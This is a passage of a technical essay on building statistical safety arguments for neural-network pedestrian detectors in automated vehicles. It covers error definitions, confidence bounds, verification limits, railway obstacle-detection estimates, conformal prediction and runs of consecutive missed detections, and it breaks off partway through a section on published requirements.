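# Arguing that a learned perception system is safe from the rate of rare failures

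## Perception errors, failures and the terms of a safety argument

To steer and brake sensibly, an automated vehicle needs a description of which objects are near, where they are and how they move. The perception component is the part of the vehicle's software that produces this description from sensor data. It usually contains a deep neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training on large numbers of labelled examples instead of from rules written by an engineer. Every such network makes mistakes, and nobody can work out from the network itself how often it will make them on the road. Engineers who must show that a vehicle is safe therefore often pick a kind of mistake that would be dangerous, count how often it occurs over a large amount of driving, and argue from the count that the rate is low enough.

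A hypothetical car has one forward-facing camera that delivers 20 frames per second. A neural network, the detector, searches each frame for pedestrians. The engineers worry about a run of misses, meaning ten consecutive frames in which the detector fails to report the same pedestrian while that person is in the car's path. Ten frames last half a second, and a car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in that time. The engineers want to claim that such a run happens less than once per million hours of driving.

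### From a camera frame to the brakes

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe automated driving functions as a loop of sensing, planning and acting. In the example car, the sensing stage consists of a detector and a tracker.

The detector processes one frame at a time and outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a confidence score. The software discards every box whose score falls below a threshold that the developers choose. Raising the threshold reduces false detections but can cause the system to miss more pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents this choice for SMIRK, an open-source emergency brake for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. Its developers set the threshold at 0.448, which discards a pedestrian with a score of 0.44 but held false alarms on their development data to one per thousand images.

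A tracker then links the detections across frames to give the planner each person's position and velocity. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic design. The tracker predicts a box in the new frame for each object it already follows, using the object's earlier motion and typically assuming constant velocity. It pairs predicted and detected boxes by their overlap, then corrects each prediction with its matching detection. A confident detection with no match starts a provisional track, which the tracker confirms after a minimum number of frames. If a confirmed track has no match, the tracker keeps predicting the object's position for a fixed number of frames before deleting the track.

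Because of that last rule, the car acts on the predicted position when a frame is missed, so one missed frame usually has no consequence, but longer gaps can. *Smart Surveillance* (2024) reports a test in which a tracker received detections only in every eighth frame. Its recall for clearly visible people fell by half, to 54.4 percent, because the predicted boxes drifted away from people who were walking. Bridging longer gaps also produces more false positives, which rose from 53 to 302 when the researchers raised the permitted gap from zero to ten frames. A tracker also cannot bridge gaps for a pedestrian the detector has not yet picked up. In the baseline of Yang and colleagues, the tracker deletes a provisional track after a single frame without a match and restarts the count towards confirmation.

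The planner uses the tracks to decide whether to brake, often by calculating the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. SMIRK orders the steps a little differently from the example car because it tracks objects with radar. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, the software passes the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules checks that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in the air. The software sends the brake command only if both checks pass.

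### What counts as an error

A false negative, or miss, is an object in the frame that the detector should have reported but did not. A false positive is a reported object that is not there. Both definitions need a rule for matching reported boxes to real objects, and projects choose different rules. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and accept a match at 0.5 or more. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, accept a match when the two centres are within two metres of each other. A badly placed box counts only as a false positive in SMIRK, but as both a false positive and a miss under the two-metre rule. Kaul and colleagues concede that an object reported 2.1 metres off may enter their statistics as a serious miss even though a real planner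 could cope with it. Published miss rates are therefore hard to compare without knowing the matching rule behind each.

The two kinds of error have different consequences. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) distinguishes a safety-critical miss, where the sensing system treats a dangerous situation as harmless, from a safety-critical "ghost", which usually starts with a false positive. In their hazard analysis for SMIRK, Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but also as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as less severe but almost uncontrollable. The controllability rating for misses assumes an attentive driver, so it doesn't apply to a vehicle that drives itself. The example claim covers only misses, and a car with a low miss rate could still brake often when there is no hazard.

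### Errors of the network and failures of the vehicle

Safety engineers use different terms for a missed pedestrian and a collision. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) uses *error* for a measurable malfunction of the network and *failure* for a malfunction of the whole driving system, such as a collision. Errors include missed objects, phantom detections, wrong positions, unreliable confidence scores and outputs that arrive too late.

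Many perception errors never become failures, often because the object is far away. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, give the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h whose detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car would take a minute to reach the pedestrian, yet common accuracy metrics give that miss the same weight as missing someone directly in front of the car.

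A short calculation shows how much the moment matters. Suppose a pedestrian stands still at distance R from a car with speed v, and the car takes a time t to react. To stop in time it must then brake at

a = v² / (2(R − vt)).

This is the simplest case of the braking model that Kaul and colleagues use. They assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a maximum deceleration of 10 m/s². A car travelling at 50 km/h, 40 metres from a pedestrian, must brake at 2.7 m/s² to stop in time. If the detector first misses the pedestrian for ten frames, the car is seven metres closer and must brake at 3.3 m/s², which is slightly less comfortable but still moderate. At 20 metres, the car needs 6.1 m/s² without the misses, but the same ten misses raise this to 10.9 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver, so the car hits the pedestrian.

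Kaul and colleagues applied such measures to three perception systems on two public driving datasets. Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors fell below their chosen thresholds for criticality, and many of the errors above the thresholds were also harmless. With one of the systems, 919 of 3,865 missed cars in one dataset would have required braking of at least 4 m/s². But the filter that selected possible collisions ignored lanes, and among missed cars in that dataset, roughly 90 percent of the supposedly critical cases lay to the side of the vehicle's path. The figures are for cars and trucks, and they come from recordings in which no planner reacted to anything. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find cases worth a closer look, and advise against using them to certify a system. The example includes the words "in the car's path" because, as these results show, the engineers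 would otherwise mostly be counting events that endanger nobody.

The rest of the vehicle may also prevent an accident after perception fails. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assumes that a perception failure leads to an accident only if the driving policy, the part that chooses manoeuvres, mishandles the same hazard. The model allows for the policy doing worse when perception has failed, as would be expected if, for example, perception missed a pedestrian.

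Failures can also arise when the system detects an object but labels it wrongly. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a fatal crash in which the software detected something throughout, but classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. Whether those frames would count towards a run of ten misses depends on whether the engineers require the right label or only a box in the right place.

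### Hazards when nothing is broken

A neural network can miss a pedestrian even when the camera delivers a sharp image, the chip computes correctly and the code has no bug. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different causes of such errors. The older series, ISO 26262, is limited to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit or a programming mistake. It assumes that the intended function is safe as long as the system carries it out. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), does not make that assumption. It covers hazards from a system that has no such fault but whose specification or performance is insufficient, and it lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly as an example. A weakness of this kind can stay hidden until particular conditions in a scenario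 expose it, such as low sun behind a person in pale clothes. The standard calls these triggering conditions. Willers and colleagues place the wrong outputs of neural networks under ISO 21448 for this reason. A manufacturer needs both standards, because a loose camera cable or a poorly trained network can cause the system to miss a pedestrian.

A manufacturer brings its evidence together in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Sämann and colleagues, the evidence can be statistical or consist of well-documented design processes. Safety cases grow large quickly. The one for SMIRK's pedestrian recognition rests on 34 documents and data sets, although the system only has to deal with one pedestrian at a time, in fine weather. A demonstrated rate of misses would be one item of evidence in a safety case.

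### Where the system drives, and how often each thing happens

The "stated use" in that definition is called the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. A claim about a detector holds only inside its domain. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues specified single-lane rural asphalt roads, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, clear daylight and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line.

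Two cars can share a domain and still meet very different conditions, because one commutes at noon and the other at night. The operational profile captures this: it gives the probability with which each kind of input occurs in actual use. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, build the profile into their definition of a network's error. They go through all possible inputs, write 1 where the network is wrong and 0 where it is right, multiply each by the probability of that input, and add up:

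error = Σ 1{network wrong on x} × (probability of x in use).

The result equals the probability of failure on demand, a measure from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. This measure is the chance that the system fails on one input drawn at random from the operational profile.

A network's error probability depends on how it is used as well as on the network itself. Suppose a detector errs on 1 percent of night images and 0.01 percent of day images. If a tenth of its images are taken at night, its probability of failure on demand is about 0.11 percent. If half are taken at night, the probability is about 0.5 percent, nearly five times as high, even though the network is the same.

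### A bound and the chance that it is wrong

The sum over all inputs is a definition and nobody can carry it out, so engineers estimate the error from a sample. Bensalem and colleagues express the result in the form

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

The engineers claim that the true error probability is at most ε (epsilon). The number δ (delta) is the chance that this bound is wrong. The bound can be wrong because a test uses a limited sample, and a poor detector can do well on it by luck. The true error probability is fixed but unknown, and only the sample varies, so δ describes the testing procedure. If the test were repeated many times, at most a fraction δ of the repetitions would give a false bound. The confidence level is 1 − δ, which differs from the degree of belief that a particular detector meets the bound.

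A detector that errs on 0.3 percent of images has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 1,000 randomly drawn images without an error. Engineers who observe 1,000 images without an error can therefore state with 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05) that the error probability is below 0.3 percent (ε = 0.003). If they want a smaller δ from the same images, they have to accept a larger ε. For 99 percent confidence (δ = 0.01), the bound rises to about 0.46 percent (ε = 0.0046).

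*Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees* (2020) gives an example from highway driving. It defines a false negative as a manoeuvre by another vehicle that the prediction failed to cover. The researchers computed an upper bound on the false negative rate with 99 percent confidence, and the rate observed in separate data stayed under the bound every time. They judged the rate too high for real self-driving, which they attributed to a lack of data, and noted that an unpredicted manoeuvre does not always lead to an accident. A valid guarantee can therefore be too weak to be useful, and it covers only the event as defined.

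A deterministic guarantee has neither ε nor δ because it excludes failures altogether. In Rueß and Burton's pattern for emergency braking, engineers define a set of safe states and prove that braking from any of them always keeps the car in the set. Such a proof needs a written definition of the states it covers. No such definition exists for camera images because, as Willers and colleagues point out, nobody can specify every way a pedestrian can look. Bensalem and colleagues regard deterministic guarantees as infeasible in practice for systems that operate in uncertain environments. They propose the statistical form as a weaker guarantee that engineers might be able to obtain.

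For the example car, the claim is "with 95% confidence, fewer than one run of ten misses per million hours of driving". Here δ is 5 percent, and ε is one event per million hours. The bound now applies to an event rate, the expected number of defined events per hour of driving, whereas the formula above bounded a probability per input. At 20 frames per second, a million hours contain 72 billion frames, so the claim allows a great many isolated misses but almost no long runs. If a million such cars each drove for one hour a day, the bound would still allow nearly one run of ten misses per day across the fleet. The number of people injured would depend on how often such a run ends in a collision, which the claim does not specify.

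## Why the network's error probability cannot be calculated, and what can be estimated

The most direct way to support the claim about the example car would be to calculate the detector's error probability from the network itself. To evaluate the sum that defines this probability, an engineer would need the right answer for every possible frame, the network's output on each one, and the operational profile.

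The error probability cannot be calculated in practice because engineers lack the right answer and the probability for every possible image, as well as the time to run the network on all of them. A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has more than seven million digits. That number is still finite, and the network is a program that finishes on each image. Given the right answers and the probabilities, a large enough computer could in principle add up the probabilities of all the images the network gets wrong. The error probability is therefore not uncomputable in the sense of computability theory, which would mean that no program could calculate it however long it ran.

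### The missing ingredients

Right answers come from a test oracle, the rule and reference data used to judge whether an output is right. For camera images the oracle is usually a person who draws boxes around pedestrians, and people can label only a tiny share of all possible frames. Some frames have no single right answer, because one labeller may take a shape at dusk for a pedestrian and another for a post. Bensalem and colleagues call the resulting error the Bayes error, and no amount of training removes it. They attribute the rest of the error partly to the network's architecture and partly to training that falls short of the best the architecture allows. Every part of the error depends on the same sum, so this division doesn't help with the calculation, though it may help developers decide what to improve.

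The operational profile would have to assign a probability to every image. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* that existing datasets are a poor guide to it. Developers usually collect training images in a balanced way, so that the network performs well on all categories, including rare ones. The share of night-time pedestrians in such a set can differ greatly from their share on the road, and the way people use the car may also change later.

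Running the network on a single frame is easy, but nobody can run it on every possible frame. The alternative is to reason about many frames at once.

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output has some property for every input in a specified set. Usually the set contains all images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the property is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every image in the set.

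Some tools translate the network and the property into constraints and pass them to a solver, which either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) reports results from this kind of query for an aviation network. Other tools calculate outer bounds on the values that each layer can produce. This is faster, but a failed proof does not show that the property is false, because the bounds may have been too loose. Bensalem and colleagues reported in 2023 that the bounding tools could handle about 10,000 hidden neurons, when state-of-the-art networks had millions. For larger networks they point to other methods, including sampling, which gives only statistical estimates. A faster verifier would raise that limit, but it would still prove statements only about small neighbourhoods of chosen images.

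A more useful property would be "whenever a pedestrian is in the image, the network reports one", but engineers cannot state this as a constraint on pixel values without a written definition of how pedestrians look. Cheng, Huang and colleagues faced the same problem in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) with an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint from camera images. They trained a small second network to recognise, from the late layers of the main one, whether the road bends to the right, and then verified only those layers. This let them prove that the main network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend, provided a monitor in the car confirms that the neuron values stay within the range found in the training data. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a bend. For traffic in adjacent lanes,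 the second network did little better than guessing.

The second network can also fail to recognise a right-hand bend, and the proof does not cover the images where it does. Cheng and colleagues therefore state that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability of such an image. To know γ, engineers would have to estimate the second network's error probability too.

Local robustness proofs do not give an error probability either. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every image. It is perfectly robust but wrong about every image that is not of a dog, so a robustness proof is evidence of correctness only where someone knows the right answer. Each proof also covers only a tiny neighbourhood around a test image. A frame that the car records next week will differ from every test image by far more than the permitted change per pixel,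 so it will lie outside all of the proven regions. A counterexample shows only that a bad input exists, and that input may be a textureless image that no camera would record on a road.

Testers have also adapted coverage measures from ordinary software testing, such as the share of neurons that a test set activates. Bensalem and colleagues report only a weak correlation between these measures and defects, so high coverage cannot be used to bound the error probability.

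### The network's own score

Many networks already output something that looks like a probability. The last step of a classifier usually turns the raw scores z₁, z₂, … for the possible classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

softmax score of class i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Training pushes the score of the labelled class towards 1 on the training images. The formula does not ensure that answers with a score of 0.99 are right 99 times out of 100, because that frequency depends on which inputs the network receives, and the formula has no term for the operational profile. The scores must also add up to one over the classes that the developers chose, so even an object unlike anything in the training data can receive a high score for one of those classes.

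A network's softmax score can be a poor guide to its errors. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports a test of several networks that were trained on street scenes and then given 1,111 images with unfamiliar obstacles. Two standard networks labelled 60 and 69 percent of the obstacle pixels as ground the robot could ride over. The researchers tried to filter out these errors by requiring a minimum softmax score, but to reach a true-positive rate of 95 percent they had to set the threshold at 1.0, the highest possible value, which left no room for adjustment. Their own network, whose confidence measure compares features by cosine similarity, reached the same rate at a threshold of 0.72. Some confidence measures therefore detect errors much better than others, but neither threshold is an error probability.

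Developers can use labelled data to rescale the network's confidence scores until they match how often the network is right. The rescaled score is an estimate from a sample, and it holds for inputs like those in the sample. It also doesn't help much with misses, because a detector that overlooks a pedestrian reports no box for that pedestrian, so there is no score to check.

### Estimating the error class by class

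The best argument for estimating the error probability from a sample of labelled images comes from railway research, which also gives a reason why that probability need not be very small.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, study freight trains that run without a driver on open tracks, where a person or a car may be in the way. The dangerous error is a miss. Their simpler test treats the network as a closed box. If a fraction p̂ of n independently chosen obstacle images produces a miss, the true miss probability p satisfies, at the chosen confidence level,

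p ≤ p̂ + 1/(2n) + z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The factor z is 3.09 for 99.9 percent confidence. With p̂ at 4 percent and a permitted margin of 0.1 percentage points, the test needs 367,702 images. Other researchers had calculated that an error probability of 10⁻¹² would require 10¹³ images. Peleska and colleagues consider that target inappropriate because no current training method guarantees an error probability below 1 percent, and their train does not need one that low.

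They are less comfortable with the word "independently". Images that look varied to a person may all exercise the network in the same way, and a closed-box test cannot reveal this. They therefore prefer a test that uses the network's internal structure to sort images into classes. Two images belong to the same class if someone could gradually change one into the other without changing the network's classification at any point. An algorithm assigns the training and validation images to these classes. The labels then show which classes are dangerous, meaning that the network reports a clear track although an obstacle is present.

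The test images come in random batches, which must each be large enough to contain at least one image from every known class. Finding that size is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets a collector has to buy to complete a set of cards. In the worked example there are ten types of obstacle and at most two on the track at once, which makes 55 combinations. With three classes of misses for each combination, there are 165 dangerous classes, plus an assumed 165 classes of false alarms. If misses make up 2 percent of all images, each dangerous class has a probability of about 0.012 percent. Covering every class takes an expected 52,617 images, and batches of 90,000 were always large enough in simulation.

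Five batches make 450,000 images. The average fraction of misses, p̄, estimates the error probability, and the standard deviation s between the w batches gives the upper confidence limit:

upper limit = p̄ + t × s/√w.

With p̄ = 0.020, s = 0.00025, w = 5 and t = 7.173 for 99.9 percent confidence, the limit is about 0.021.

The test images may also not include every class. Peleska and colleagues suppose that an unknown class exists and simulate how common it could be without appearing in the test. At a probability of 10⁻⁴ per image, it would have appeared in every batch. At 10⁻⁵, it was absent from one of the five batches, and they take this value as the upper limit. A direct calculation gives a similar figure: a class with a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ has about a one in a thousand chance of being absent from all 450,000 images. To be safe, they count every image in an unknown class as a miss.

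This is a more thorough test than a plain count, but the numbers are fictitious because no public dataset of real obstacles on railway tracks existed at the time. The example shows how the calculation works, not how any network performed. The number of images needed depends heavily on the number of classes. With ten times as many classes, each a tenth as likely, the expected number for one batch would rise from about 53,000 to about 716,000. The definition of a class also refers to the network's output, so in principle an image of an empty track could change gradually into one of an overlooked obstacle while the output stays at "clear". The engineers would still need labels to tell the safe images from the dangerous ones.

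The sorting also does not remove the need for a representative sample. The confidence limit holds for the population from which the images come, and Peleska and colleagues expect to need many artificially altered images to reach the required numbers. If so, the limit applies to the artificial mixture and may not hold for the railway. The oracle must also check why the network gave its answer. Following ANSI/UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, they count a right answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason, for example if it recognises a hat only because there is a face underneath.

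### From a 4 percent error to one miss in ten million hours

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, explain how a network that misses 4 percent of obstacles could still serve in a safety function. They aim for safety integrity level 3 (SIL-3), the second strictest of four levels in railway standards. For obstacle detection, this level requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour. They consider it adequate for freight trains because a collision would endanger fewer people than one involving a passenger train. They limit the speed to 120 km/h because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for faster trains.

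Each detection module in their design has two channels with separate cameras and processors. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles and the misses are independent, the module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them. A model of the module that includes faults in the sensors and the voting logic gives the same result, because those faults hardly matter by comparison. Assuming two obstacles or spells of degraded camera data per day, a single module would produce 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its own inputs.)

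That is over a thousand times too many, so the design combines three modules and brakes the train unless all three agree. A dangerous miss then requires all six channels to fail together:

(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The result is about 300 times better than SIL-3 requires, and each factor in it is large enough to measure with a few hundred thousand images.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from assuming that the channels fail independently. With two obstacles a day, the six channels together can miss at most 1.2 obstacles in a million if the miss rate is to stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Suppose all six channels miss the same one obstacle in 100,000, perhaps a dark object on dark ballast at dusk. Those obstacles alone would cause 8 × 10⁻⁷ misses per hour, eight times the limit, and nobody could tell this from the 4 percent figure.

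Gleirscher and colleagues recognize that they need evidence for independence, and they propose a statistical test. For each image, they identify the pixels essential to each channel's answer, then apply a chi-squared test, a standard check for a relationship between two variables, to the two sets of pixels. If the test finds a relationship, the developers must retrain or redesign the network. But two good detectors ought to rely on the same pixels, namely those that show the obstacle, and detectors that rely on different pixels can still both fail in poor light. Even a test that compared the misses themselves would need an enormous number of images to show that joint misses are as rare as one in a million.

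The researchers also acknowledge a regulatory problem. The European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a remedy only for random hardware faults, but a network's misses are systematic. The researchers would therefore rely on ANSI/UL 4600 for certification.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses repeated images in a similar way for aviation. It starts from a requirement that failures to confirm a certain airport sign must occur in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of an aircraft's taxi operations. The software confirms a sign only after enough detections in a series of images, so the researchers can relate the requirement to the probability of a miss in each image. Any such calculation needs an assumption about how a miss in one image affects the chance of a miss in the next.

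### Estimating the error cell by cell

Zhao and colleagues stay closer to the original sum. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the network's error probability within each cell, and weight the results by how often inputs from that cell occur in use:

error probability = Σ (share of use in cell i) × (error probability within cell i).

The method relies on the observation that, in image datasets, images with different right answers always lie at least a certain distance apart. This distance is several times larger than the neighbourhoods in typical robustness studies. If the cells are small enough, all the images in one cell should therefore have the same right answer.

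A simple example uses points on a square instead of images. The researchers estimate the minimum distance from the data and divide the square into 250 × 250 cells. They approximate the operational profile by spreading each data point into a small bump and adding up the bumps. If the data points in a cell agree, their label becomes the right answer for the whole cell. If they disagree, the researchers set the cell's error probability to 1, the worst case. If a cell is empty, they run the network on random points in it and use the majority answer as the label. They then test the network on random points in every labelled cell, count the disagreements with the cell's label, and combine the results into an estimate with an upper confidence bound.

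They applied the method to three sets of artificial points and two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten categories).

| Data | Cells evaluated | Error on ordinary test data | Cell-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |
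| MNIST | 170,000 | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.53% | 23.44% |

For all three sets of points, the estimate is lower than the error on ordinary test data. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the networks' robustness. But if the test points follow the operational profile, both columns estimate the same quantity, and the 97.5 percent upper bound in the main example is only 0.49 percent, which is hard to reconcile with an observed error of 1.8 percent. The empty cells may be part of the reason. If the network is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, the method takes the network's own majority vote as the correct label and records no error there. Zhao and colleagues state the assumption behind this step, that the network beats random guessing in every cell, and call it a strong one. The printed bound is also questionable, because it agrees with the printed variance only if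 that figure is really a standard deviation. If the figure is a variance, their formula gives a bound of 0.88 percent.

Images are much harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and 250 divisions per pixel would make about 10^1,880 cells. The researchers therefore used another network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, divided that smaller space, and evaluated only the most used cells. They left out the variance for the image datasets, so those estimates have no confidence bound.

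Leaving out cells also limits how low a cautious bound on the error probability can go. Zhao and colleagues suggest evaluating enough cells to cover, for example, 99 percent of use and assuming an error probability of 1 in the rest, so the bound can never fall below 1 percent. To support a bound of one in ten million, the evaluated cells would have to cover 99.99999 percent of use, and the estimated profile would have to be accurate to the same degree. The method also assumes that inputs are evenly distributed within each cell and that the estimates for different cells are independent. The researchers describe their solutions as preliminary and doubt that any other method is equally rigorous under weaker assumptions.

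A longer version of the work, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), places the estimate within a safety case. A hazard analysis and a fault tree of the whole system give a tolerable error probability for the network, which the cell-based estimate must not exceed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) keeps the weighting but assigns each test case to a class in a model of the operational design domain, then re-weights the test results by the modelled probability of each class. These classes are far easier to handle than cells of pixels, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the modelled probabilities, and a class that looks safe on average can still contain rare failures.

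Bensalem and colleagues propose adding a runtime monitor, a program that checks each input as the system runs. They group earlier inputs by their features inside the network and draw boxes around regions of good and bad behaviour. The system accepts a decision that falls in a good box and rejects one that falls in a bad box. They give one statistical guarantee for the decisions within a box and another for the chance that a future input falls in a known box. They do not combine the two into a single error bound, but leave that for future work.

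### Conformal prediction and the number of dangerous examples

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that needs neither a model of the network nor a known probability distribution. It assumes only that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses it to set the threshold at which a system warns drivers of danger.

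Their procedure starts with M past situations that turned out to be unsafe. A prediction model gives each a safety score, for instance the predicted distance to the nearest car. The system then scores each new situation and issues a warning unless the score is higher than nearly all of the M unsafe ones. If the new situation is in fact unsafe, exchangeability makes it equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the ranking. It can escape a warning only by landing in one of the top places, and the probability of that is at most

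ε + 1/(M + 1),

where ε is the fraction of the ranking that the engineers leave without a warning. The proof works for any scoring method, although a poor one leads to many false alarms.

To guarantee a miss rate below 5 percent, the engineers need more than 1/0.05 − 1 = 19 unsafe examples. Luo and colleagues find that about 30 are enough for good results. In a test on recorded driving, the miss rate stayed below 5 percent with few false alarms.

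The conformal guarantee needs only thirty examples because it is weaker than the ε-and-δ form. To claim with 95 percent confidence that a finished detector misses fewer than 5 percent of dangerous situations, engineers would have to test it on 59 such situations without a miss. The conformal guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, so the particular system they build may miss more than 5 percent. Misses may also cluster. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but that it could matter to a company with a large fleet. They found no strong correlation between misses in two driving datasets.

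The procedure needs about 1/ε dangerous examples, which is impractical when failures must be rare. Suppose the example car encounters ten pedestrians in its path per hour. Allowing fewer than one run of ten misses per million hours then means failing on fewer than one encounter in ten million. With fewer than about ten million examples, the procedure can guarantee that rate only by issuing a warning every time. Luo and colleagues also prove that more elaborate rules based on the same ranking cannot avoid these false alarms. With T dangerous examples, the false alarm rate is at least 1 − (1 + T)ε, so a million examples would still leave false alarms in at least about 90 percent of safe situations.

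Researchers who test single detectors usually set much looser targets. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested object detection with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Before computing any results, they set limits of 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ per frame at an error probability δ of 0.05. The strictest of these is a thousand times looser than one in ten million. A company that had recorded and labelled ten million encounters with pedestrians could judge the example claim by counting the runs of misses directly, without conformal prediction.

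## Choosing the event to count: runs of missed detections

The simplest measure of a detector's failures is the per-frame miss rate, the share of frames in which it misses a pedestrian. If the example car's detector has a miss rate of 5 percent and a pedestrian stays in view for ten seconds, the detector misses that person in about ten of the 200 frames. If those ten frames are far apart, the tracker predicts the pedestrian's position across each gap and the car drives as it would have without the misses. If all ten come in a row just when the car should start braking, the car may hit the pedestrian. The miss rate is 5 percent in both cases, so it is a poor measure of danger.

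### From braking distance to a number of frames

How long a run has to be before it is dangerous depends on how much distance the car has to spare. A car with speed v at distance R from a standing pedestrian covers vt while it reacts and v²/(2a) while it brakes. It can cover the remaining distance without seeing the pedestrian and still stop in time. Dividing that distance by the speed gives a time, and multiplying by the frame rate f gives a number of frames:

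tolerable misses = f × (R − vt − v²/(2a)) / v.

With the values that Kaul and colleagues assume, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 10 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs 13.8 metres to stop. The rest of the distance is to spare:

| Distance to the pedestrian | Time the car can go without a detection | Whole frames at 20 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 0.09 s | 1 |
| 20 m | 0.45 s | 8 |
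| 25 m | 0.81 s | 16 |
| 30 m | 1.17 s | 23 |
| 40 m | 1.89 s | 37 |

The example claim's run of ten frames, or half a second, suits a pedestrian about 21 metres ahead, or 35 metres ahead if the engineers want the car to brake at no more than 4 m/s². Any fixed run length is therefore too strict for distant pedestrians and too lenient for very close ones. Engineers could vary the length with distance and speed, but a fixed length within a stated range of distances is easier to count and explain. They should also state the length in seconds, because half a second is five frames at 10 frames per second and fifteen at 30.

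The tracker changes the number again. If it is already following the pedestrian, the car does not lose that person until the tracker drops the track. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) includes this delay in a case study of a car approaching a stopped car in a city. The lidar detector delivers ten frames per second. The dangerous behaviour is an interruption of braking, and the paper uses calculation and simulation to find the shortest interruption that leads to a crash.

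In the worst case, the interruption begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car. The approaching car has been braking gently from 40 km/h and is still moving at about 7.9 m/s. With the stopped car gone from its records, it accelerates at 3.02 m/s². After 0.48 seconds it has reached 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, and its emergency braking of 2.86 m/s² needs 15.4 metres. A longer interruption causes a crash. At ten frames per second, 0.48 seconds takes up five frames. The tracker deletes an object only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector must miss the stopped car 14 times in a row. These brakes are weak, and a car with stronger ones could survive a much longer interruption, so the run length to count depends on the vehicle as well as the detector.

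Counting only consecutive misses can also leave out dangerous cases. Suppose the detector misses a new pedestrian for nine frames, detects them once, then misses them for nine more. In the tracker that Yang and colleagues use as a baseline, the single detection starts a provisional track, which the next miss deletes. The car has then gone 19 frames, almost a second, without a confirmed track, yet there was no run of ten misses. Salay and colleagues avoid this by counting every approach with at least 14 misses, consecutive or not. Their count includes some harmless cases, such as two separate groups of nine misses that the tracker can bridge, so it is conservative.

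### Published requirements on sequences and rates

Two published requirements limit misses within a short sequence of frames. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) consider an automated car approaching a pedestrian crossing with a 30-frame-per-second camera. They require the detector to miss any given object in at most one of five frames. They allow one miss because limited computing power may keep the network from finding every object in every frame, and because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame.

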